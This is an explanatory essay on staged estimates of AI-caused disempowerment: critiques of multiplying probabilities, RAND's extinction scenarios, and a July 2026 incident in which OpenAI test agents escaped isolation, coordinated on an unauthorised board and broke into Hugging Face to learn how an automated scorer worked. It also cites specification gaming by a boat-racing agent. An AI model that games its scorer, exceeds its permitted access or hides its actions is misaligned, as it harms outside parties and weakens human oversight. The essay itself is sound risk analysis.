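A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog produced a staged estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The blogger objected to their near-certainty of doom and put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the institute where Soares works, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms first restated the five stages in more detail, and the blogger agreed that the restatement was accurate:

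| Way to avoid catastrophe, if the earlier ones have failed | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People never build AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the great majority of such systems safe | 70% | 30% |
| New alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| People catch dangerous AI, shut it down and ban it worldwide | 60% | 40% |
| Advanced AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

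The chance that all five fail is:

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percent

The last two stages divide what Carlsmith calls correction. If powerful AI exists and every attempt to align it has failed, the chance of catastrophe is 32 percent (0.40 × 0.80). That is slightly higher than Carlsmith's 26 percent for his last two steps combined, and close to the roughly 30 percent that his 2021 figures imply once someone has deployed a misaligned system. The blogger's overall figure is half of Carlsmith's because the blogger is much more hopeful about alignment, with the two alignment stages leaving only a 9 percent chance that powerful AI ends up misaligned.

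The blogger gives a 60 percent chance of catching and banning the AI because he or she expects that an AI would try something deeply harmful before it was capable enough to succeed, and that people would then probably shut it down. Soares had told Carlsmith that such containable disasters would be rare. If Soares were right and the chance of catching and banning the AI were zero, the blogger's overall figure would rise only to 6.5 percent (0.081 × 0.80). So most of the blogger's disagreement with the book must come from differing views on alignment.

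The stage is also demanding. In Harms's wording, people have to notice the danger, shut the systems down, ban them everywhere and hold back development until they have solved alignment for the long run. A country that switched off one rogue system and carried on as before would not pass. The blogger had also counted a possible global ban toward the 10 percent in the first stage, which covers the whole future up to a very distant date. Readers therefore can't use these figures to separate the effects of a ban from the effects of technical difficulty.

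The exact condition for the last two stages is also uncertain. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes the blogger's definition of catastrophic misalignment by default, under which building a superintelligence with roughly current methods "would kill or disempower everyone". Taken literally, this means that an AI that fails the second stage could already win, so the fifth stage's 20 percent chance that it couldn't would not apply. Without the fifth stage, the late figure would be 40 percent instead of 32, and the overall risk would be 3.2 percent. The blogger probably meant something looser, since the fifth stage would otherwise have no purpose.

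Harms accuses the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy, partly because the five stages leave out other routes to disaster. The largest is misuse, in which people use an obedient AI to commit an enormous crime. The blogger put the chance of that at 8 percent in the same review. Adding it to the 2.6 percent from the five stages gives about 10.6 percent, three-quarters of which comes from misuse. Harms also mentions a world in which most AIs are aligned but one rogue system holds humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. People could also lose power gradually as they try to keep up with AI competitors. The 2.6 percent does not obviously include either possibility.

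These omissions weaken the overall figure more than the 32 percent. Misuse doesn't begin with a misaligned AI, so it shouldn't affect the estimate of what follows from one. The lone rogue system and the gradual loss of power do matter, because in both cases some misaligned systems could disempower humanity even if training had made the great majority safe. In the second stage, the blogger treats the danger as over once training has made most systems safe. Harms says the blogger acknowledged some errors in the review and updated in response, but Harms's restatement still ends at 2.6 percent.

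### Sequences without probabilities

Other authors describe similar steps without estimating their probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues contrast their own argument with earlier ones, including one that the philosopher Leonard Dung made in 2024. Dung argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, and that they will build it if they can. He also argues that some of this AI will be misaligned and will try to disempower humanity. If so, it should succeed, because it would be trying to do something it is capable of.

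The doubt about correction therefore depends mostly on what "capable" means. One critic observes that taking over the world requires more ability as technology advances. A gun gives its owner little power over others who also have guns, and a very intelligent AI may have little power in a world full of other very intelligent AIs. The last step is nearly certain if "capable" means able to defeat the defences that exist when the AI acts, but the first premise is then much harder to establish. Defining it as able to defeat today's defences makes the first premise easier to establish, but the last step could then easily fail.

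The same critic doubts that misaligned systems would fight people. In economic models of war, parties with different goals usually bargain because fighting wastes resources, even though they care nothing for each other. Dung replied that a single powerful agent with no concern for people would plausibly take control, though he found the outcome hard to predict if the AI were less unified or only partly misaligned. The disagreement affects both an AI's motive to seek power and how much control people would lose, since an AI that prefers a settlement might leave them some lasting share, a possibility Carlsmith had considered.

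Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines the late step more directly. He mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power, then asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. The answer depends on the kind of disempowerment. Bales argues that the most radical forms would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He thinks more work is needed to show that radical disempowerment is likely. He gives no probability, but his argument is a reason to estimate a lower chance of disempowerment if one assumes only that AI has gained a lot of power.

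In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki separated two routes to permanent disempowerment. In the first, a hazardous AI process has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and the resulting catastrophe destroys people's ability to preserve or recover what they need to govern themselves. The second may involve no catastrophe. People hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone is not enough to disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the systems.

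The two routes have different late steps. After a catastrophe, the main question is whether people can recover, whereas in a gradual transfer it is whether they can still reverse the arrangement when they notice what they have lost. A staged estimate that requires great damage before disempowerment may count only the first route. As an invented example, a forecaster who gives misaligned AI a 25 percent chance of disempowering humanity through a catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance of doing so gradually if there is no such catastrophe, should arrive at:

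0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.325, or 32.5 percent

Sienicki and Sienicki assign no numbers to either route and say they do not estimate the probability of extinction. They warn that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula would hide important differences between the ways AI could cause harm. They include an equation for the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but they regard it as shorthand because neither quantity has an agreed scale.

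Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. For each, Chin maps a path from a hazard, such as a dangerous capability, through an event to the resulting harm. Chin maps these paths to find points where safety measures could interrupt them, and explicitly does not aim for a quantitative model.

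### The models compared

The table lists what each late step assumes, with a cell left empty where the author gave no figure or date. The blogger's late figure combines the last two stages. Bates's respondents gave estimates for a system that already had the power to do great damage. Without that assumption, their figure falls from 57 to 48.5 percent, which is fairer to compare with the blogger's 32 percent.

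| Model | What the late step assumes | Outcome | Deadline | Late step | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bates, all respondents | AGI has the power to do a lot of damage, and nobody ordered a catastrophe | Permanent disempowerment of roughly all humans; overall risk is for existential catastrophe | No limit | 57% | 18.7% from the steps, 23.2% asked directly |
| Bates, self-described experts | The same | The same | No limit | 75.9% | 29.6% from the steps, 39.1% asked directly |
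| Bentham's Bulldog, as restated by Harms | AI that could seize power exists, and alignment has failed | Everyone dies or is radically disempowered | Very distant future | 32% | 2.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extremely powerful AI exists, and alignment has failed | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | 10% to 90%, as examples | At least 5% |
| Dung | AI is able to disempower humanity and tries to | Permanent disempowerment, including extinction | 2100 | | |
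| Bales | AI has gained substantial power | Several forms of human disempowerment | | | |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, through catastrophe | AI has contributed to a civilisation-scale disaster | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | | | |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, gradual | People have handed important decisions to AI | Permanent disempowerment | | | |
| Chin | A hazard has led to sudden or gradual loss of control | Harm to people and society | | | |

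## Whether multiplying steps biases the result

Several people who estimated the risk by multiplying steps also distrusted the method. Kokotajlo and Soares both put the overall risk above the product of their own figures, and Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy. The multiplication rule is exact, so the complaint is about the numbers people multiply. If each number is slightly too low, the product can be far too low. But the disempowerment figure is only one of those numbers, so it can be about right, or even too high, when the product is too low.

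### Yudkowsky's three claims

The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works. One of his examples is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him at most an even chance at each:

0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016, or about 2 percent

Trump won the nomination. Morris (2016) reports that Silver and his team had compared him to earlier candidates whose campaigns had failed, such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann.

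*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis, which makes three claims:

1. A forecaster should judge each step as if all the earlier ones had happened, but people who only imagine those steps change their view of the world too little.
2. There may be other ways to reach the outcome, so the listed steps may not all have to happen.
3. People tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so.

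By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. An even chance at each of the last two would have given him 25 percent, but prediction markets gave him about 75 percent. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver imagined the last stages in 2015, he didn't consider how much he would have learned about Trump from the first four successes. The markets also had months of polls and results that Silver had lacked, so the gap probably overstates his mistake.

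*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes a later passage in which Silver wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate. With six equally likely stages, a total of 10 to 15 percent means 68 to 73 percent for each stage instead of 50. An error of about 20 points per stage was enough to make the total too low by a factor of six or more. But we can't tell from one surprising nomination how often the method fails.

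### Failing to update on earlier steps

Suppose a forecaster thinks there are two kinds of world, equally likely. In a dangerous world, each of three steps has a 90 percent chance of happening. In a safe world, each has a 10 percent chance. The chance that all three happen is:

(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 0.365, or 36.5 percent

Before anything has happened, each step has a 50 percent chance. Multiplying those figures gives only 12.5 percent, because they ignore what each step would reveal about the world. If the first step happens, the world is probably a dangerous one, and the second step becomes much more likely:

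| Step | Chance that the world is dangerous, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 90% | 82% |
| Third | 98.8% | 89% |

These conditional figures multiply to 36.5 percent, which is the correct result. A forecaster who understood the principle but adjusted her estimates only half as much as she should have, giving 66 and 70 percent for the last two steps, would get 23 percent.

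In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that the probabilities of later steps, given the earlier ones, should often be very high. If the first surprising steps on a list come true, some underlying force probably connects them, and whoever wrote the list probably understood something about it. Carlsmith agrees, and suggests three things that might connect his premises: a fast or concentrated take-off, a generally incompetent civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. But he sees little connection between how easy alignment is and either when APS systems arrive or how well society responds.

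Of the earlier premises, the one just before the disempowerment step is probably the most informative about it. How well people respond to warnings partly determines both whether misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage and whether people can regain control afterwards.

The invited reviewers' figures give a rough idea of how much this might matter. Suppose someone gives equal weight to each of the eleven reviewers who estimated both steps, treating each as a possible description of the world. Their average for disempowerment is 50 percent. If the damage then occurs, she should give more weight to the reviewers who had expected it, and the average rises to 53 percent. Without the two anonymous reviewers, it rises from 52 to 59. (The calculation treats "over 80%" as 80 and "far below 1%" as zero, and it leaves out whatever the first three premises would reveal about who was right.)

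The adjustment could be much larger for someone who starts with a low figure. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent confident in a view that gives high-impact failures a 20 percent chance and disempowerment 2 percent. She gives the other 10 percent to a view like Soares's, with 95 percent for both. Averaging the two disempowerment figures gives about 11 percent. But the damage would be strong evidence for the pessimistic view, whose weight should rise from 10 to about 35 percent once it occurs. Her disempowerment figure should then be:

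0.345 × 0.95 + 0.655 × 0.02 ≈ 0.34, or 34 percent

This offers a way to test the superforecasters' 5 percent. A forecaster who held the panel's medians for high-impact failures and disempowerment would put the chance of both at 1.25 percent. Soares's figures imply about 90 percent. If she gave his view more than 1.4 percent weight (1.25 / 90), that alone would push her estimate above 1.25 percent. So anyone who agrees with both medians must be almost certain that Soares is wrong about these steps. Some superforecasters may have been that confident. Others may have thought the pessimists had a small but real chance of being right, but forgotten that a trillion dollars of damage would make the pessimists much more credible.

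Updating properly can also lower the disempowerment figure. Suppose a forecaster gives Soares an even chance of being right that the range in which AI is dangerous but containable is narrow. If the range is narrow, she thinks a trillion dollars of damage is 40 percent likely and disempowerment after it is 90 percent likely. If it is wide, containable disasters are common, so she gives the damage 90 percent and disempowerment after it only 20. A simple average of the disempowerment figures is 55 percent. But the damage is more likely if the range is wide, so when it happens she should lean towards that view:

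(0.40 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 0.42, or 42 percent

In this case, a forecaster who failed to update would be too pessimistic, so the first part of the fallacy does not always make the disempowerment figure too low. The direction of the error depends on whether the damage is better evidence that humans are incompetent or that AI fails before it can win.

### Avoiding extreme probabilities

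Soares gives a rule of thumb for the third claim. If people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, their answers drift towards 50 percent and the product drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between these two figures, and Soares worried that it was an artifact of the method.

The problem gets worse as the number of steps grows. If a conclusion is 90 percent likely and is split into 24 equally likely steps, each step must have a conditional probability of about 99.6 percent. A person who assigns 95 percent to each step will sound confident but get only 29 percent for the conclusion.

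Carlsmith's six figures run from 40 to 95 percent, and four are 65 or higher, so they don't cluster around 50. More importantly, most of the reduction comes from his low figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and he gives reasons for both. Those reasons may be wrong, but the number of steps can't show that they are.

Forecasters do sometimes give extreme probabilities. A third of the superforecasters who worked alone put the probability of disempowerment at 1 percent or less. AI Expert 1 gave 0.1 percent to each of the last two premises, which together divide the total by a million. People may be more reluctant to give very high probabilities. Lifland thought this was a particular danger for AI, because if it is hard to stop new groups from building dangerous systems, a very high probability could be correct and still feel overconfident.

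A preference for probabilities near the middle of the range lowers high estimates for individual steps and raises low ones. If someone believes a step is 95 percent likely but writes 80 percent, the product will be about a sixth too low, whereas writing 5 percent for a step they believe is 0.5 percent likely makes it ten times too high.

### Other routes to the same outcome

Carlsmith accepts the second claim and calls his total a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside the six premises, which would make up roughly 15 to 30 percent of the new total. In his exchange with Soares, he mentioned another such case, where alignment is easy but people fail anyway. He did not think these routes came close to accounting for half of the risk, because nearly any scenario in which AI takes over includes great damage, full disempowerment and a hard alignment problem.

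Routes to catastrophe that Carlsmith's premises leave out are a reason to raise the overall risk, but not the 40 percent for his fifth premise, which applies only to worlds where the first four premises are true. If an obedient AI or a system that nobody had an incentive to build destroyed humanity, the total would be too low, but the 40 percent could still be right. Adding these routes to the 40 percent would make it too high.

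### Which side needs everything to go right

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that every event in a series must happen for there to be a catastrophe. An argument is disjunctive if any one of several events is enough. On Carlsmith's account, survival is disjunctive, because humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if any premise is false.

Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity will survive to 2070 only if there are at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent:

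0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225, or a 22.5 percent chance of survival

He uses these numbers, which are not his own estimates, to argue that the same cautious habits that produce a low risk estimate in Carlsmith's version produce a high one here. He thinks a forecaster should write out a conjunctive case for each side and then reconcile them.

Carlsmith found this helpful but thought the result depended mainly on whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive. For example, a fairly competent research community might solve an easy alignment problem in less than 20 years. If humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5 percent to about 46 percent (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30). With an 80 percent chance instead, it rises to about 85 percent.

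A forecaster can split the disempowerment step into stages the AI must complete or stages people must complete. After a trillion dollars of damage, a misaligned system might need to escape shutdown, gain resources, defeat organised resistance and keep control permanently. If each stage has an 80 percent chance of success, given success at the earlier ones, the system succeeds 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). But people might need to identify the cause, agree on a response, remove the systems and prevent anyone from building more. With the same conditional chance at each of these stages, people keep control 41 percent of the time. A forecaster who accepts both sets of figures contradicts herself, because the first implies a 41 percent chance of disempowerment and the second implies 59 percent.

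Lifland's "win condition" is a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. One such state might combine an agreement among the leading developers to slow down, safer AI that monitors for dangerous systems, and much more alignment research. He did not want to abandon the other framing, and thought forecasters should at least use both and compare the answers.

Long lists can also bias an estimate upward. If someone names ten independent routes to a takeover and gives each a 7 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 52 percent. If each really has a 2 percent chance, the total should be only 18 percent. A pessimist who says that two dozen problems must all be solved before AI is safe may be making the same kind of error as the sceptic who lists two dozen steps to doom, because the problems may have common solutions, and solving some of them may be good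 evidence that people can solve the rest.

### The case for using steps

Some events do require many things to happen. Carlsmith gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying probabilities is appropriate in such cases, despite concerns about the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks forecasters should divide an argument into as many steps as it has uncertain claims. If one underlying cause links several steps, they should make that cause a separate step. In the Trump example, that step might have been whether he was an unusually effective campaigner, with some allowance for the chance that he could win even if he wasn't.

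Carlsmith also warns that an argument with few steps can hide how much has to happen. The disempowerment premise, for example, requires AI systems to take power from roughly all humans and to keep it permanently. A forecaster who pictures a successful AI coup might say 70 percent, then realise that she has considered only the takeover. If she thinks a takeover would have a 60 percent chance of being permanent, her answer should be 42 percent. Thorstad's doubts about permanence might never have come up if someone had asked him only whether AI would take power.

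Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky called one of his forecasts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that an organisation would freeze his body after death and people would one day revive him. Kaufman replied to each of the three claims:

- He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had said so in a footnote. He agreed that it is hard to absorb the imagined news fully, but he had tried. For instance, he gave a low chance to the possibility that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a society able to scan his brain would probably have cheap, powerful computers.
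- He saw only one likely route to revival. The main alternative, repairing his body instead of simulating his brain, had less than a 0.1 percent chance in his view.
- He admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He corrected this later. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how likely success would have to be for him to sign up.

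Kaufman's main argument for the method is that businesses use it successfully. A company can estimate how many people will see an advertisement, what share of them will visit its website, and what share of those visitors will buy something. He says multiplying these estimates predicts sales better than guessing the total directly. Thinking through the steps also helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do.

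The business example supports the arithmetic more than it supports the AI estimates. A company can measure what share of its visitors buy something, which is already conditional on their having visited, but nobody can measure how often humanity recovers after misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage. Kaufman thought Yudkowsky's two examples were too few to settle whether the method usually helps, and asked readers for more.

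### Carlsmith's shorter and positive versions

Carlsmith knew about these objections when he wrote the report, and tried to check for them in an appendix. His shorter version has three steps:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| Building ones that won't seek power is much harder than building attractive ones that will | 35% |
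| Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe | 20% |

The product is 4.6 percent, slightly below the 5.1 percent from his six premises. If using more steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have produced a higher one.

The two versions don't quite agree. The shorter one omits the incentives premise, which is why the second step has 35 percent instead of 40. Carlsmith explains that without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look attractive enough to deploy. The first two steps multiply to 22.75 percent. Since his six premises give a 5.14 percent chance of catastrophe, the final step should be at least:

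0.0514 / 0.2275 ≈ 0.226, or 22.6 percent

This is a minimum because the shorter version also counts catastrophes in worlds without strong incentives. His 20 percent is a little too low, though rounding may explain the difference. If the difference came entirely from the disempowerment step, the probability of that step would be at most about 35 percent instead of 40.

Carlsmith also rewrote the argument in positive terms, with premises such as "this power-seeking won't scale to the point of permanently disempowering" humanity. He gave that premise 60 percent, consistent with the 40 percent he gave its opposite. He did this to catch people who give any claim a low probability because that feels properly sceptical. Such a person might give 30 percent to humanity losing control and, when asked the reverse, 30 percent to humanity keeping it.

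Soares objected that this does nothing about the multiple-stage fallacy, since the positive version still lets humanity survive if any one step goes well. Carlsmith confirmed that he had mainly meant it to address framing. He had also deliberately made the versions consistent, and said he was so used to the six premises that the exercise probably did little to remove bias. A better test would give different versions to different people who had never seen the report.

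Soares's own quick estimates were lower with six steps than with three, as he had predicted. But he gave the disempowerment step 95 percent in the six-step version, so that figure could be too low by at most 5 percentage points.

### Direct estimates compared with products

At the end of its survey, Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether multiplying their six probabilities gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given without the steps, and if so, in which direction. In the figures they submitted, AI Expert 1's probabilities multiply to about 0.00001 percent, close to this person's overall estimate of 0.000009 percent, but AI Experts 4 and 9 gave overall estimates far above their products. Agreement is weak evidence that the steps are unbiased, because a forecaster may have found the overall figure by multiplying the probabilities.

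The panel's final direct estimate was 1 percent, but multiplying its median estimates for each step gives 0.2 percent. Closing that gap by changing only the disempowerment figure would require raising it from 5 to about 24 percent. But the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' overall estimates, so the gap doesn't show that they underestimated this step.

Bates's survey allows a closer comparison because it reports averages. Its respondents put the overall risk at 23.2 percent on average, while their average answers for the steps multiply to 18.7 percent. If they had understated every step by the same proportion, raising each by about 4 percent of its value would remove the difference, and the disempowerment figure would rise from 57 to 59 percent. So even if the multiple-stage fallacy caused the whole gap, the disempowerment figure might need only a small correction.

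Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65 percent, but the product of his step probabilities was 44 percent. He gave the disempowerment step 95 percent, and raising that to 100 would bring the product only to about 46 percent. Nearly all of the gap between his two figures must therefore come from other steps or other routes to catastrophe.

These comparisons would measure the bias only if the direct estimates were accurate. People may also overestimate the chance of a catastrophe when they picture it as a single story. Carlsmith makes the general point that a flaw in one method doesn't show that another is better.

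### Experiments on splitting events

In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people's probability estimates depend on how an event is described, including whether it is divided into parts. For example, people tend to give a lower figure for death from natural causes than the total they give when asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Naming the parts brings to mind possibilities that the general description left out.

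Later experiments found limits to this effect. Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that naming atypical examples can lower an estimate. People rated death from disease as less likely when the question named a few atypical diseases and then added "or any other disease". The examples seem to have made them think of disease too narrowly.

These experiments mostly concern alternatives, any one of which would make the event happen. The premises of a staged estimate must all be true for catastrophe to occur, so support theory does not predict that dividing the argument into premises will make it seem more likely. The theory is more relevant to lists of mechanisms within a premise. Someone who has just read about hacking, persuasion and biological weapons may give a higher chance of disempowerment than someone who has read only the word "takeover". A list of ways to shut down an AI system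 could lower the estimate. If the listed methods are far-fetched, the reader may forget more ordinary ones.

In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. Many would rather bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, with each marble put back after the draw, than on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. The seven-draw bet has only a 48 percent chance of winning (0.9⁷). People also tended to prefer the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, though that bet has a 52 percent chance of winning.

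The first result is a reason to multiply steps, because people may overestimate the chance that a long series of likely events will all happen. The second supports Lifland's concern about the number of groups that could build dangerous AI, because people may underestimate the chance that at least one of many attempts will succeed. But the marble bets had known odds and independent draws. The main difficulty with the disempowerment step is imagining a world where AI has already done enormous damage and revising other beliefs to fit it, and the bets don't test whether people can do that.

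### Asking about disempowerment more carefully

The biases don't all push the disempowerment figure in one direction:

| What the forecaster does | Likely error in the disempowerment figure |
|---|---|
| Forgets that people must have mishandled earlier warnings | Too low |
| Judges one typical system and forgets how many groups could build others | Too low |
| Treats takeover as a long series of obstacles without doing the same for correction | Too low |
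| Forgets that great damage may be a sign of systems that fail before they can win | Too high |
| Pictures a takeover without asking whether it would be permanent | Too high |
| Lists many ways for AI to win and few ways for people to stop it | Too high |
| Avoids figures near 0 or 100 percent | Very low figures too high, very high figures too low |

The case for an upward correction is strongest for people who give a figure near zero but admit that the pessimists might be right. It is weaker for figures near the middle, including Carlsmith's 40 percent. His figure could be too low because he updated too little, but his shorter argument gives no evidence that the number of steps lowered it.

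A more careful survey could reduce several of these errors:

1. Before asking for a number, ask forecasters to explain how alignment turned out to be hard, why someone deployed the systems anyway, and how the damage reached a trillion dollars. This makes it harder to imagine today's world with a disaster added.
2. Ask for separate disempowerment figures under a fast and a slow take-off, and under a competent and an incompetent response to earlier warnings. Then ask how likely each condition is once the damage has occurred, since those weights may differ from the ones people would give today.
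3. Ask some forecasters for the chance that humanity permanently loses control and others for the chance that it doesn't. With similar groups, the two averages should add up to about 100 percent.
4. Give equally detailed accounts of how AI systems might win and how people might stop them, and ask about permanence separately.
5. Ask for a direct estimate of the chance that high-impact failures and disempowerment both happen, preferably on a different day. If it differs from the product, show both numbers to the forecaster and ask which one to change.

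## What scenario studies and real incidents say about the last steps

The estimates above are judgements about a disaster that has not happened, but they can be compared with some outside evidence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation have studied whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems, and these incidents give some idea of how quickly people notice such behaviour and how they respond.

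### Whether AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet, but did not consider whether it would try.

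RAND's 2025 report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are too numerous and live too far apart. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves. The AI would have to find and kill those people after the workers who kept its power and data centres running had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team as saying they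 could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

The third scenario came closest to disproving the team's hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, though they were unsure what AI would contribute. Someone would have to make the gases on a huge scale without international monitors stopping it.

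In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that has them, perhaps unintentionally.

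The team gave no probability. Vermeer says that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and that he and his colleagues doubted the value of such predictions for policy. Their method could not have produced a figure anyway, because one workable scenario is enough to disprove the hypothesis, however unlikely that scenario is.

The study has limited bearing on disempowerment, which does not require anyone to die. People in remote communities might ensure the species survives without regaining any influence over the world. A power-seeking AI would not need extinction as an objective, and it could keep human workers alive to run its power stations. Of the four requirements, only access to physical systems and skill at persuasion and concealment clearly apply to disempowerment.

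RAND's findings are therefore a reason to lower only the part of a disempowerment estimate that comes from extinction. Suppose a forecaster's 40 percent estimate consists of 10 points for extinction and 30 for futures in which people survive without power. If the study persuades her to halve the extinction part, her total falls to 35 percent.

A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND argued that extinction would be easy for an AI that had already taken control, because it could force some people to kill others and would have no reason to hurry. The obstacles RAND describes mostly apply to an AI that starts without power and has to act in secret, so many of them would no longer exist if disempowerment came first.

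### The evidence before 2026

In 2023, researchers had almost nothing to study on correction. Hadshar reviewed the evidence for misalignment and power-seeking that year, but not for the disempowerment step, and found it "concerning but inconclusive". She found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system achieves its goal as written but not as intended. In a well-known example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent went round in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race.

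None of the known cases had been catastrophic. There were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI, so nobody could observe how well people would correct it. But Hadshar cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from the goals their designers intended, sometimes very suddenly. If larger systems behave like that, people may get little warning before a failure becomes serious.

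Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI and no sceptics. Several said that evidence of this kind was only a small part of their reason for concern and that they relied more on conceptual arguments. A new incident might therefore change their estimates less than it would change a sceptic's.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

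OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

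This looks like a small case of misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. The agents gained access they were not meant to have and used it to pursue an unintended goal. But their goal seems to have been to pass a test, not to gain lasting power over people. Carlsmith's premises also concern deployed systems, and these models were still being tested. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and OpenAI says its product safeguards would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

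OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of unauthorised internet access | Agent tests continued in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | Staff traced it to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
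| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and staff found that they had gained administrator access to it | Took the service offline, added restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | Asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
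| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and informed the company |

OpenAI took 12 days from 8 July, or nearly eight weeks from the first sighting in May, to connect its agents with the attack. Even the alert on 19 July was for separate activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

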